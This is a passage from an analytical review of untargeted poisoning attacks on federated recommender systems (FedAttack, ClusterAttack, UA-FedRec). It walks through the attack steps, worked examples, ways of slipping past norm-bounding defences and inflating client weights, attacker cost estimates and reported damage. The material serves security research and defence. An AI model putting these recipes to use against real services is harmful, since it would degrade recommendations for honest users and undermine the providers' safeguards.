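### What each attacker needs to know

Wu and colleagues object to general poisoning attacks partly because these attacks require knowledge that a real attacker may not have, such as honest clients' updates and the server's aggregation rule. Most attacks built for recommenders require less knowledge.

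| Attack | Malicious share in tests | Honest clients' updates | Items | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE, Fang, DYN-OPT | 20% or more in general research | Mean or spread, at least as an estimate | Nothing beyond the shared model | Fang and DYN-OPT can be fitted to it |
| FedAttack | 1–5% | No access | A large part of the catalogue; 60% still works well | Unknown |
| ClusterAttack | 0.5–5% | No access; estimates their size from malicious clients' own data | All item embeddings, which the server sends | Unknown |
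| UA-FedRec | 0.1–10% | No access; estimates them in the same way | Text of some articles; 10% is enough | Unknown |
| Spattack-O | 1–10% | Sees all of them | All items, or a limited number per client | Not needed |
| Spattack-L | 3–15% | No access; sends random noise | As for Spattack-O | Not needed |

Spattack-O is a worst case because its attacker would have to read every honest client's gradients in every round, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard with so many users. Spattack-L doesn't require this, but they test it against defences with larger shares of malicious clients, from 5% to 15%.

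FedAttack, ClusterAttack and UA-FedRec all require normal user data on the malicious clients. ClusterAttack and UA-FedRec use it to work out what an honest update would look like, and FedAttack uses it to infer a user embedding. Hacked devices already hold such data, but for newly registered accounts the attacker would have to make up a history, presumably with some loss of realism. Spattack-L needs no history, so it suits new accounts best.

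### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues take untargeted attacks seriously, arguing that a competitor could benefit from an accuracy loss of only a few percentage points and that the victim might never notice. A provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no benchmark showing that 85% was possible. But they object that researchers assume the attacker controls too many clients. Google's keyboard app Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million Android devices.

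"Back to the Drawing Board: A Critical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Production Federated ..." proposes upper limits on the share of clients an attacker can realistically compromise: 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into the software on each device, whereas data poisoning needs only false data. Both limits are informed estimates based on surveys and discussions with specialists, not measurements of real botnets.

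Controlling a large share of clients is difficult and expensive. An attacker can buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent access to a network of hacked devices, or plant malicious code in a popular app. The devices must then evade anti-malware services, and engineers must keep updating the malicious code because the app changes often. A team with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords, faking advertising clicks or holding data to ransom. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably also control the server and so would not need to poison the model through clients.

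At $25 a phone, enough phones for 1% of a service's users cost $250,000 if the service has a million users, not counting the work of writing code. For 100 million users, the phones cost $25 million. In the film experiments, 1% is 60 phones, or $1,500.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks within their limits on handwritten characters, small photographs and purchase records, with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. They concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but this is the weaker part of their case. For handwritten characters, they report in their introduction that model poisoning by 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, but in their results section they put the loss at about 2 points. On purchase records the loss was 9 points, which is large for one client in 10,000. They also score an attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches while under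 attack, so a model that trained well for 200 rounds and then collapsed could count as almost unharmed. A provider that kept old versions could restore the best one, but only if it noticed the collapse and stopped training.

Their results for robust rules are stronger. Within the proposed limits, no attack caused a loss of more than about 1 point when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. Even at 1%, most losses stayed below 1 point. They also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds at 0.1%. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean fully withstood these attacks, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points.

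None of these tests involves item embeddings that only a few clients update, and the result at 1% does not hold for recommenders. With norm bounding on the news recommender that Yi and colleagues tested, their attack at 1% still cut AUC from 66.9% to 57.0%. For recommenders, then, reassurance has to come mostly from the limit on how many clients an attacker can control.

The attacks appear to need a larger share of malicious clients than that limit allows. ClusterAttack and UA-FedRec are model poisoning attacks, for which Shejwalkar and colleagues set the limit at 0.01%, so a share of 1% is a hundred times too high. Yu and colleagues still found a 15% loss of hits at 0.5%, and Yi and colleagues report that UA-FedRec works at 0.1%, which is ten times the limit.

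*FedAttack* doesn't fit either category neatly. It falsifies only the training examples, which suggests that the 0.1% limit applies. But the attacker chooses those examples by reading the current embeddings on the device. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider that combination unrealistic, because an attacker with that much access would simply falsify the update. Wu and colleagues mention that the attacker could train a substitute model instead of reading the real one.

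### Whether fake accounts change the calculation

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system already stops one person from posing as many clients, and say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that registering accounts is easy, but they don't say what an account costs or how many would pass the site's checks.

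Who is right depends on what the server accepts as a client. If any program with a valid login can send an update, the objection is much weaker, because an attacker can simulate thousands of phones on one computer and pay only the registration cost for each client instead of $25.

A server can instead require proof that each update comes from the genuine app on a genuine device, and accept only one client per device. Each malicious client then needs its own phone again. This would make model poisoning much harder, because the attacker has to tamper with the app without failing the check. It would do less against data poisoning, because someone with a fake account on a real phone can tap on whatever they like and the genuine app will turn those taps into a valid update. Fake accounts therefore weaken the objection a good deal for services that recognise clients by login, but much less for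 services that verify devices.

Later research has mostly addressed other parts of the argument. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* that carefully designed attacks also get past newer robust rules, which clip or filter updates in new ways. This gives reason to doubt the defences, but it doesn't make clients easier to control. Wu and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues on why label flipping is ineffective when the attacker controls too few clients, and they test shares of 1% to 5%, all above the proposed limits.

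### Which federated recommenders are in use

Most recommenders still run in the cloud, according to *on device recommender systems*, a 2024 Web Conference tutorial. Mi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on federated recommenders concentrates on basic tasks and neglects more practical settings, which severely limits deployment.

The largest documented deployment is in Gboard, Google's keyboard. Google's *A Scalable Approach for Partially Local Federated Learning* (2021) reports that the deployment improved recommendations for hundreds of millions of users. The method keeps some parameters permanently on the device. When Google applies it to matrix factorization, those parameters are the user embeddings, the same split that the attack papers assume. The report is evidence of past scale and doesn't establish what Gboard runs in 2026. For a service with 300 million users, a malicious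 share of 1% would be 3 million devices, and 0.01% would be 30,000.

In a more recent case from Apple, Ji and colleagues trained a model to decide which app should handle a virtual assistant request, such as one to play music. They trained it both on devices and in simulation. In the simulations, federated training reached an accuracy of 85.2% with 10,000 devices per round and 83% with 1,000, compared with 85.6% for ordinary central training.

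Apple's system chooses among the apps that can play music, which is a much smaller problem than ranking 40,000 places, so the attacks on item embeddings may not apply to it directly. To protect privacy, the system also clips each device's update to a small maximum size and adds random noise to the total. Clipping is the same operation as norm bounding, a defence that the attack papers treat as optional. In 2021, by contrast, Shejwalkar and colleagues described plain averaging as the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice.

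Documented cases of a large shop, film service or news site training its main recommender this way are harder to find. One obstacle is the size of recommenders' embedding tables, which *Practical Federated Recommendation Model Learning Using ORAM with Controlled Privacy* (2025) says makes ordinary federated learning impractical for them. The paper's system, FEDORA, lets each user download and train only a small part of the tables, and hides from the server which part. Smaller projects continue. Singh (2026) offers a production-ready software library for Android and iOS that draws up a shortlist in the cloud and re-ranks it on the phone. It was tested on public datasets and data from a pilot.

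Some designs that make deployment easier would also hinder attackers. ClusterAttack sorts all item embeddings into clusters, which a malicious client can't do in one round if it receives only a small part of the table. But such designs can also restrict defenses. *SecEmb* (Mai et al., 2025) reduces communication by up to 90 times with a protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server. Because the server can't compare individual updates, it could not run Krum or take a median in the usual way.

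## Falsifying the training examples

An attacker can choose a malicious client's training examples without changing its training code. FedAttack (Wu et al., 2022) chooses them with a technique that engineers normally use to improve recommenders.

### From a training aid to an attack

Rendle and colleagues draw the pairs for BPR training at random, so most of the negative items are easy. A model that has learned that a user likes comedies already ranks a random horror film below those comedies. The factor 1 − σ is then close to zero, so training on the pair barely changes the model. Many systems therefore look for hard negatives, which are items that the user has not interacted with but the model scores highly.

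But a high-scoring item may be one that the user would like, and training on it as a negative then teaches the model something false. *Enhanced Bayesian Personalized Ranking for Robust Hard Negative Sampling in Recommender Systems* (2024) warns that such false negatives become more likely as the negatives get harder. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), false negatives are common enough that research has shifted towards detecting and avoiding them. *SAHC-NS* (2026), a sampling method for recommenders, picks harder negatives when the available items are easy, but not when they are already hard.

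Ordinary hard sampling often searches only a small random pool, which keeps the risk down. The highest-scoring of ten films drawn from a catalogue of 3,416 has an average rank of about 311. FedAttack searches the whole catalogue and takes the very top, where the items the user would enjoy are concentrated. It works as follows:

1. The malicious client computes its user embedding from the real history on the device.
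2. It takes the dot product of that embedding with the embedding of every item the attacker knows about.
3. If the history contains K liked items, the client labels the K closest items as disliked.
4. It labels the K farthest items as liked and discards the real positives.
5. It pairs the two groups at random, runs the ordinary training code on the K pairs and uploads the resulting gradients.

The client makes a new selection in each round it joins. In the film data that Wu and colleagues use, K averages roughly 160, so one client's false labels cover nearly a tenth of the catalogue. In their beauty product data, K is about seven, and the labels cover about 14 of 54,542 products.

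### An example with four films

Suppose a malicious client has the user embedding u = (1, 2) and one liked film in its history, so K is 1. The attacker knows four other films.

| Film | Embedding | Score | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | Disliked |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | – |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | – |
| D | (0, −1) | −2 | Liked |

The "liked" film D scores 5 points below the "disliked" film A, so the factor 1 − σ(−5) is 0.993. The gradient is −0.993 × u for film D and +0.993 × u for film A. With honest labels, the factor would be 0.007 and the gradients about 1/150 as long.

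Suppose again that the learning rate is 0.1 and that no other client uploads gradients for these films. The server moves film A to (0.90, 0.80) and film D to (0.10, −0.80). Film A's score for this client falls from 3 to 2.50, and film D's rises from −2 to −1.50. After three such rounds the scores are 1.54 and −0.54. Film A now ranks below film B, so in the next round the client labels film B as disliked instead.

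Honest users receive the same altered embeddings. For a user with the embedding (2, 1), film A originally ranked first with a score of 3, ahead of film C with 2. After the three rounds, film A scores only 1.83 and film C ranks first, while film D has risen from −1 to 0.17. For a user at (−1, −2), whose tastes are the opposite of the malicious client's, film D was the favourite, and its score drops from 2 to 0.54. The attack pulls films A and D towards each other, which makes them harder to tell apart for anyone whose tastes depend on the difference between them. Neither film's score changes for a user at (2, −1), because that embedding is at right angles to u.

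### Why the errors accumulate

Wu and colleagues argue that random errors largely cancel out, whereas the influence of hard examples builds up. The four films show one way this can happen. A second malicious client with the embedding (−1, −2) would have film D as its closest film and film A as its farthest, so it would label film D as disliked and film A as liked. The resulting gradients would make the server move film A in the direction of (−1, −2), as it did for the first client, so the two clients would reinforce each other despite having opposite tastes.

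With random label errors, the direction of each push has no such relation to where the film lies. If 60 clients, or 1% of the users in the film data, each push a film equally hard in a random direction, their combined push is typically about eight times (√60) as strong as a single one. It would be 60 times as strong if they all pushed the same way. Real malicious clients have varied tastes and select different films, so FedAttack should fall somewhere between these extremes.

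Training on honest clients counteracts the attack. When film A falls in the rankings of people who have watched it, their own training pairs produce larger gradients, which raise it again. The damage from a small number of malicious clients should therefore level off where the honest and malicious gradients balance.

Yu and colleagues see the unmodified training code as FedAttack's main limitation, and the example supports this view. The factor of 0.993 is already close to its maximum of 1, so no other choice of labels could make that pair's gradients noticeably longer.

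### Resemblance to users with few or varied interactions

A malicious client uploads gradients for about 2K items, as many as an honest client with K liked items and K random negatives. Wu and colleagues also compared how similar each client's positive and negative items were to its user embedding, grouping users by history length. On honest clients with short histories, the similarity of the positive items was low on average and varied widely. A person who has watched only three unrelated films gives the model little evidence of her taste, so the next film she watches may be far from the model's estimate. On malicious clients with long histories, the items falsely labeled positive had a similar range of similarities. Honest users who deliberately seek variety also produce training pairs like these malicious ones.

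The resemblance is weaker for the negatives. Most of a malicious client's negatives are close to the user embedding, while honest clients in these experiments draw theirs at random from the whole catalogue. This difference would be smaller if the honest clients trained on hard negatives. The resemblance is also between malicious clients with long histories and honest clients with short ones, and an honest user with three films would normally send gradients for far fewer items. But the server sees neither the labels nor the user embedding, so it cannot make the comparison that Wu and colleagues made. They report that the attack gets past several standard defences.

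### How much damage FedAttack did

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and 3,416 films, and on Amazon Beauty, with 40,226 users. Beauty is much sparser, with an average of nine interactions per user compared with 164 for MovieLens. They attacked two recommenders, NCF and BERT4Rec. NCF (neural collaborative filtering) replaces the dot product with a neural network, while BERT4Rec infers a user's current interests from the sequence of items in their history. FedAttack selects its examples by dot product in both cases, so the items it treats as closest may not be exactly the ones that NCF scores highest.

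Each batch contained 16 clients, and training lasted at most 50 epochs. If the server draws clients at random, about 15% of batches contain at least one malicious client when 1% of clients are malicious, and about 56% do when 5% are. Wu and colleagues ranked each hidden item against the full catalogue and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives HR@5 without any defence, and the last column shows the most damaging of the five general attacks when 5% of clients are malicious.

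| Recommender and data | No attack | FedAttack, 1% | FedAttack, 2% | FedAttack, 5% | Best general attack, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, films | 0.0135 | 0.0124 (−8%) | 0.0116 (−14%) | 0.0109 (−19%) | 0.0120 (−11%) |
| NCF, beauty | 0.0125 | 0.0112 (−10%) | 0.0107 (−14%) | 0.0098 (−22%) | 0.0110 (−12%) |
| BERT4Rec, films | 0.0550 | 0.0511 (−7%) | 0.0484 (−12%) | 0.0459 (−17%) | 0.0501 (−9%) |
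| BERT4Rec, beauty | 0.0159 | 0.0137 (−14%) | 0.0132 (−17%) | 0.0122 (−23%) | 0.0139 (−13%) |

In all four rows, FedAttack did more damage with 2% of clients than any general attack with 5%. The comparison with label flipping is the most informative, since both methods falsify labels and differ mainly in which items they choose. For NCF on the film data, label flipping by 5% of clients reduced hits by 4%, against 19% for FedAttack. This is good evidence that choosing hard examples accounts for most of the effect, at least in this set-up. Zhang and colleagues later tested FedAttack under different conditions and found it no more harmful than label flipping.

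The losses are small in absolute terms. NCF put the hidden film in the top five for 135 of every 10,000 users before the attack, 124 with 1% of clients malicious and 109 with 5%. Random ranking would do so for about 15, so the attacked recommender was still far better than chance, though NCF had not been very accurate to begin with. With 1% of clients malicious, the drop is about seven users among nearly 6,000, although Wu and colleagues report that FedAttack's lead over the other attacks is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

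Adding malicious clients also brings diminishing returns. Five times as many did only 2.4 times as much damage to NCF on the film data, which fits the idea that honest clients' updates counteract the attack more strongly as the rankings get worse.

The results for BERT4Rec on beauty products, where the relative losses are largest, contain an error. In every row of the published results, nDCG@5 is higher than HR@5, such as 0.0161 against 0.0159 without an attack. This is impossible with one hidden item per user, because each hit adds 1 to the HR@5 total and at most 1 to the nDCG@5 total. At least one of the two sets must be wrong, so the other three rows are safer evidence.

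All of these recommenders learn a separate embedding for each item's ID. Yi and colleagues say that FedAttack is effective only against recommenders of this type, which excludes news recommenders that compute an article's embedding from its text.

### When the attacker knows only part of the catalogue

An attacker can collect a list of products by crawling a shop's public pages, but the list may be incomplete. Wu and colleagues simulated this by giving the malicious clients, 5% of all clients, random subsets of the film catalogue. The attack still worked well when the subset contained 60% of the films, but weakened when the subset was much smaller. They attribute this to small subsets lacking examples that are hard enough.

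Some arithmetic supports this for films. If K is 160 and the attacker knows 60% of the catalogue, the 160 closest known films come from roughly the top 270 overall. If the attacker knows only 10%, or about 340 films, the 160 closest and the 160 farthest make up nearly all of them. The client then labels the better half of a random sample as disliked and the worse half as liked, so many of the pairs involve films of middling rank.

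Wu and colleagues observed a similar pattern for beauty products, but the explanation fits less well there. With K at seven, an attacker who knows a tenth of the products would still find negatives within about the top 70 of 54,542. The attack probably loses effect because the attacker never touches the other nine tenths of the catalogue.

Where the server sends every client the full table of item embeddings, the attacker doesn't need to crawl anything.

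### Whether FedAttack came first

The sign-reversal attack of 2020 contradicts the claim by Wu and colleagues to have been first, if taken literally. Chen and colleagues borrowed that attack from general research, but in the same paper they also devised their own, which exploits Adam, a training method that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. In their system, clients report these averages to the server along with their new parameter values. Because two different gradients can sometimes lead to the same parameter value, a malicious client can choose a false gradient that corrupts the averages but leaves its reported parameters looking normal. The server then passes the corrupted averages to every client in the next round. This "camouflage" attack reduced precision when 40% of clients were malicious.

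The camouflage attack exploits the training method and would apply to other federated models that use Adam in this way. It also required a very large share of clients and was meant to show why a new defence was necessary. FedAttack appears to be the first untargeted attack on federated recommenders that works by data poisoning, and the first both designed around how recommenders learn and tested with only a few per cent of clients. Wu and colleagues also claim to be the first to use hard sampling to attack federated recommendation, and the paper by Chen and colleagues does not contradict this.

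FedAttack has no clear successor among the data-poisoning attacks of 2025 and 2026, and research on untargeted attacks has moved towards model poisoning. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) observes that most attacks on federated recommenders tamper with client updates rather than inject fake users. It includes FedAttack among them, though FedAttack fits only loosely because it falsifies the labels and leaves the user's profile and the computed gradients unaltered. Other new work has gone into promoting items. *DARTS* (2025), for example, is a targeted attack on federated recommenders that, like BERT4Rec, learn from the order of a user's interactions.

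## Corrupting how items are represented

An attacker who writes updates directly can move item embeddings in any direction, but still has to decide which direction does harm. The attacker can't see honest users' losses, so ClusterAttack, by Yu and colleagues, and UA-FedRec, by Yi and colleagues, both target the items' positions relative to one another, which malicious clients can see.

### Pulling items into clusters

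A recommender can give two films different scores only if their embeddings differ. ClusterAttack shrinks those differences. When the server selects a malicious client, the client does the following:

1. It receives the current item embeddings and sorts them into K clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each item in the cluster whose centre is nearest.
2. For every item, it computes a gradient that will make the server move the item towards the centre of its cluster.
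3. It also computes an honest update from the real history on the device, to find out how long normal gradients are.
4. It shortens any false gradient that exceeds a limit, then uploads the result.

The client otherwise trains its own user embedding normally, and if the recommender uses a neural network to predict scores, it sends the true gradient for that network.

The loss that the client minimises in step 2 is the within-cluster variance:

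L_attack = sum over all items of ‖v − c‖²

Here v is an item's embedding, c is the centre of its cluster (the average of the cluster's embeddings), and ‖v − c‖ is the distance between them. The gradient for an item is 2(v − c). It points directly away from the centre, so the server moves the item towards the centre when it subtracts the gradient. The gradient shrinks as the item approaches the centre, so the pull weakens as the attack succeeds.

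The limit in step 4 is

b = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the honest item gradients. The client draws λ at random between 0 and 3, separately for each item. Suppose honest gradients have an average length of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and λ comes out at 1.5. The limit is then 1.25. A false gradient of (0, 2) has length 2, so the client sends (0, 1.25) instead, which points the same way. Yu and colleagues assume that honest lengths follow a bell curve, in which case hardly any lie above μ + 3σ and no false gradient is conspicuously long.

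Each false gradient is about as long as an honest one, so much of the attacker's advantage probably comes from each malicious client updating every item. With 1% of clients malicious, an average place in the Gowalla check-in data receives about four malicious gradients for every honest one, even when the honest count includes gradients for randomly drawn negative items. For an average film in the MovieLens data, honest gradients outnumber malicious ones by about nine to one.

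### How a ranking loses its meaning

In the following example, k-means has put films A and B in a cluster centred at (0, 2), and films C and D in another centred at (3.5, 0.5). The attack then moves each film to a tenth of its original distance from its cluster's centre, which lowers L_attack from 3 to 0.03. The last two columns show the scores before and after the attack for users with the embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 1), assuming that these embeddings stay fixed.

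| Film | Embedding before | Embedding after | Score for (1, 2) | Score for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 3) | (0, 2.1) | 6 → 4.2 | 3 → 2.1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1.9) | 2 → 3.8 | 1 → 1.9 |
| C | (3, 1) | (3.45, 0.55) | 5 → 4.55 | 7 → 7.45 |
| D | (4, 0) | (3.55, 0.45) | 4 → 4.45 | 8 → 7.55 |

The user at (1, 2) liked film A best, but it now ranks third, behind film D, which used to score 2 points less. Film A scored highest because it was some way from the centre of its cluster, and the attack has removed nearly all of that distance. Each film now scores about the same as the centre of its cluster, which is 4 for the first cluster and 4.5 for the second, so both films in the second cluster outrank both films in the first.

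For the user at (2, 1), the order hasn't changed, but film D's lead over film C has dropped from 1 point to 0.1. Suppose that the user at (1, 2) has watched film C but not film D, and that her device now sends an ordinary BPR update with a learning rate of 0.1. If these films receive no other updates, film C rises to 7.64 for the user at (2, 1) and film D falls to 7.36, which puts film C ahead. Before the attack, the same training pair would have left film D ahead by 0.78. The order within a cluster now depends largely on which devices reported last.

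### Choosing the number of clusters

Fewer clusters should make the attack stronger, because each cluster then contains more items that the recommender can't tell apart. If k-means divides the 3,706 films into two clusters, each contains about 1,850 on average, compared with 74 for 50 clusters. But with few clusters, the attacker has to pull together films that honest users' updates keep pushing apart, and a small number of malicious clients may not be able to do this.

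The attacker can't observe how much worse the recommendations have become, but can compute L_attack whenever the server sends out new embeddings. ClusterAttack uses this to adjust K. After each round in which the attacker takes part, it updates a running average of L_attack and notes whether the average has gone up or down. Once the rises outnumber the falls by 100, it concludes that the task is too hard and increases K. Once the falls outnumber the rises by 100, it decreases K to attempt a stronger attack. With K limited to between 1 and 50, the rules are

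larger K = K + √(50 − K), rounded down

smaller K = K − √(K − 1), rounded down

so that from 8 clusters the attacker would go up to 14 or down to 5. Each change takes at least 100 rounds with a malicious client present. At a malicious share of 1% and 50 clients per round, that means about 250 rounds of training, so K can change at most about 23 times in 6,000 rounds.

Yu and colleagues tested this on the film data by setting the initial number of clusters, K, to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and either keeping K fixed or letting it change. When K was fixed, the damage varied widely, and the smallest values weren't always the most harmful. They attribute this to the attacker having too few clients to bring the loss down. When K could change, the attack did more damage at every initial value and depended less on which one was chosen.

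A single cluster might also work badly for a geometric reason. If all items move towards one centre in equal proportion, every gap between scores shrinks by the same factor and no user's ranking changes. Honest clients could then restore the gaps by lengthening their user embeddings. Lengthening the embeddings can't restore them when there are two or more clusters, because the gaps inside clusters shrink while those between clusters remain.

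Whether K can be adjusted affects how realistic the attack is. Yu and colleagues tuned their settings on a validation set of one item held back from each user's history. A real attacker would have no such data for honest users and would have to guess a starting value for K.

### How much damage ClusterAttack did

In the main experiments, 1% of clients were malicious (60 users for the film data and about 300 for the check-ins). Yu and colleagues attacked matrix factorization and SASRec, a neural network that predicts a user's next item from the order of their previous items. The table gives HR@5 without a defence, averaged over five runs. Fang was the most damaging of the other attacks in every case.

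| Recommender and data | No attack | ClusterAttack | Fang | FedAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, films | 0.0355 | 0.0245 (−31%) | −14% | −5% |
| Matrix factorization, check-ins | 0.0252 | 0.0166 (−34%) | −16% | −6% |
| SASRec, films | 0.1081 | 0.0655 (−39%) | −17% | −7% |
| SASRec, check-ins | 0.0325 | 0.0222 (−32%) | −14% | −6% |

ClusterAttack did about twice as much damage as Fang and five to six times as much as FedAttack. The recommenders still performed far better than chance. Matrix factorization put the hidden film in the top five for 355 of every 10,000 users before the attack and 245 after it, while random ranking would do so for about 14.

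SASRec represents a user through the embeddings of the items in their history, so corrupted item embeddings distort both the user and item representations used to compute a score. This might explain its 39% loss on films, but the check-in data don't support that explanation, because SASRec lost slightly less than matrix factorization there. The large surplus of malicious gradients for rarely visited places also had no clear effect on the results. Matrix factorization lost only 3 points more on check-ins than on films, and SASRec lost 8 points less.

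For matrix factorization on films, ClusterAttack reduced hits by 15% when 0.5% of clients were malicious, 31% at 1% and 45% at 5%. Doubling the attackers from 30 to 60 roughly doubled the damage, but a further fivefold increase raised it by less than half. This would be expected if the pull weakens as items approach their centres. At 0.5%, none of the other attacks tested reduced hits by more than 4%.

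Yu and colleagues, who designed the attack, reported these figures. Zhang and colleagues later measured much weaker effects under different conditions. Yu and colleagues also designed a defence, UNION, that trains honest clients to keep item embeddings spread out.

### Recommenders that read the news

A separate embedding for each item suits films, which stay in a catalogue for years. News articles are often out of date before many people have clicked on them, so news recommenders work from their text. In the systems that Yi and colleagues attacked, clients jointly train two neural networks. The news model turns a headline into 400 numbers, and the user model computes the user embedding from the articles a person has clicked on.

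A malicious update changes the weights of the news model, which determine the embedding of every article, including those not yet written. The attacker therefore can't move articles' embeddings one at a time, the way ClusterAttack moves those of films.

This requires that clients can update the news model. In Efficient-FedRec, an earlier design by Yi and some of the same co-authors, the server keeps the news model and exchanges only article embeddings and the smaller user model with clients. A malicious client could presumably still falsify what it reports about the embeddings, but it could not directly write the news model's update.

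### How UA-FedRec falsifies an update

UA-FedRec corrupts the news model, the user model and the weight that the server gives to the malicious client's update.

For the news model, the attacker reverses the relationships between articles. Yi and colleagues give the example of a reader who has opened an article about the best PlayStation 5 games. She is likely to be interested in one about a new Marvel game and less likely to open one about American aid to Ukraine. A good news model puts the two game articles close together and the war article far away. The attacker finds the most similar and least similar article for each article it knows, as measured by the dot product of their embeddings, and then minimises

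L_news = sum over articles of (squared distance to the least similar article − squared distance to the most similar one)

Suppose the PlayStation article is at a squared distance of 2 from the Marvel article and 20 from the war article, so it contributes the difference, 18, to the sum. If the attacker changes these distances to 5 and 12, the contribution falls to 7, and the recommender becomes more likely to offer war reporting to someone who reads about games.

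UA-FedRec separates similar items, whereas ClusterAttack keeps them together and makes them hard to tell apart. UA-FedRec's loss has no minimum because the representations of two articles can always move further apart. The attacker therefore limits the length of the whole news-model update to μ + 3σ, where μ and σ are again the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of honest updates computed on the malicious clients.

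One of the datasets has 65,238 articles, so comparing them all with each other involves about 2.1 billion pairs. To save time, the attacker repeats the search only once every 100 rounds. Yi and colleagues checked this shortcut by comparing the similarity scores of 10,000 pairs of articles in models saved 100 rounds apart, and found correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

For the user model, the attacker sends an update that works against the honest ones. All malicious clients compute honest updates from their real data and pool them, including clients that the server hasn't selected in that round. For each number in the update, the attacker then sends

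μ − λσ × (sign of μ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the malicious clients. λ is usually 3. The four honest gradients in the earlier aggregation example had a mean of about −0.63 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. Since the mean is negative, the attacker sends −0.63 + 3 × 0.29, or about +0.24, which pushes the other way. If the honest values had agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the result would have been −0.33. That update would have been weaker than an honest one but would still have pushed in the right direction. The attack therefore reverses only those parts of the update on which clients disagree enough, namely where σ is more than a third of the size of μ.

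Finally, the attacker overstates each malicious client's number of training examples, which the server uses to weight the updates. A malicious client reports the average for honest data plus three standard deviations, rounded down. In MIND, a public dataset from Microsoft's news website, users have 3.14 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 3.00, so the client claims

3.14 + 3 × 3.00 = 12.14, rounded down to 12

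This is well within the normal range, since the most active user has 62. In a round with 49 honest clients of average size, a malicious client that reported its size truthfully would have 2% of the total weight. Claiming 12 examples raises its share to 7%, almost as much as four average clients have. In Feeds, a dataset from Microsoft's news app, the number of examples per client varies more, with an average of 23.35 and a standard deviation of 45.24. The same rule lets a malicious client there claim 159 examples and get 12% of the weight.

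### How much damage UA-FedRec did

Yi and colleagues tested the attack on two news recommenders. NRMS uses attention, a method of weighting the most relevant words and articles, in both of its networks. LSTUR reads headlines with a convolutional network and combines an embedding for each user with a network that processes their clicks in order. The malicious share was 1%, with 500 malicious clients for MIND and 100 for Feeds. (The full MIND data contain 94,057 users, of whom 500 would be about 0.5%; the 1% presumably refers only to those who take part in training.)

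The table gives AUC in per cent, with no defence in place. Random guessing scores 50, and the fourth column shows how much of the recommender's advantage over that score the attack removed.

| Recommender and data | No attack | UA-FedRec | Advantage lost | Most damaging general attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS, MIND | 66.73 | 55.81 | 65% | 59.52 (LIE) |
| LSTUR, MIND | 66.67 | 54.33 | 74% | 63.56 (LIE) |
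| NRMS, Feeds | 65.05 | 58.96 | 40% | 61.04 (Fang) |
| LSTUR, Feeds | 65.17 | 59.36 | 38% | 61.81 (Fang) |

Before the attack, NRMS ranked a clicked MIND article above an unclicked one about two-thirds of the time. Afterwards it did so 56% of the time, which is not much better than chance. In the same tests, three data poisoning methods each changed AUC by less than half a point. These were FedAttack, label flipping and a method in which malicious clients click only on unpopular articles.

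The attack did less damage on Feeds than on MIND, and Yi and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that honest updates are more reliable on Feeds, where each user has about seven times as many examples. The attack settings may also have contributed. For LSTUR, the attackers used a limit of 1.5 standard deviations instead of 3 for both networks on one dataset, which weakened the attack, but Yi and colleagues identify that dataset as Feeds in the main text and MIND in the appendix. Exaggerated example counts can't explain the difference, because they give malicious clients more weight on Feeds.

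Yi and colleagues removed each part of the attack in turn to see which ones matter. Removing either the reversed article similarities or the exaggerated counts weakened the attack, but removing the reversed user model weakened it only a little. They reason that once the article embeddings are wrong, the user model can't infer anyone's interests from them, so corrupting it as well adds little.

They also varied the share of malicious clients from 0.1% to 10%. Damage grew with the share, and they describe the attack as still effective at 0.1%. At that share, malicious clients take part in only about one round in 20, but shared weights may partly offset this because each malicious update affects every article.

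The attack doesn't require a complete list of articles either. When the attacker knew only 10% of the MIND articles, the AUC of NRMS fell to 56.02, almost the same as the 55.81 with full knowledge. It fell to 55.36 at 20% and 54.70 at 50%, so knowing half the articles did slightly more harm than knowing them all. Yi and colleagues conclude from the three partial results that more knowledge helps the attacker find similar and dissimilar articles more accurately. But the result with full knowledge doesn't fit that trend, so it is safer to conclude that the proportion known makes little difference above 10%.

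FedAttack, by contrast, weakened when the attacker knew only a small part of the catalogue. Falsifying the gradient of one film's embedding has no direct effect on a film the attacker doesn't know about. But a news model that has learned to separate similar headlines will apply the same faulty rule to headlines the attacker has never seen. News headlines are also public, so an attacker could easily collect 10% of them.

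### Recommenders built on language models

Spattack, a successor to these attacks by Zhang and colleagues, again targets recommenders with a separate embedding for each item. Other recent research has moved to recommenders built on large language models, which rely on text more than news recommenders do. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that attackers can promote or demote items in these systems by editing the items' descriptions. A seller who writes a product's description could do this without controlling anyone else's device.

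Most of this work concerns promotion and centralized training. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) attack recommenders that combine text with images. They found that false clicks have limited influence on where such a model places an item, and that changing only the text or only the image often fails because the other still identifies the item correctly. Their attack changes both together to move the item's combined representation towards the average of bestselling items in its category. Across four datasets, it got the promoted item into the top 20 for an average of 73% of honest users.

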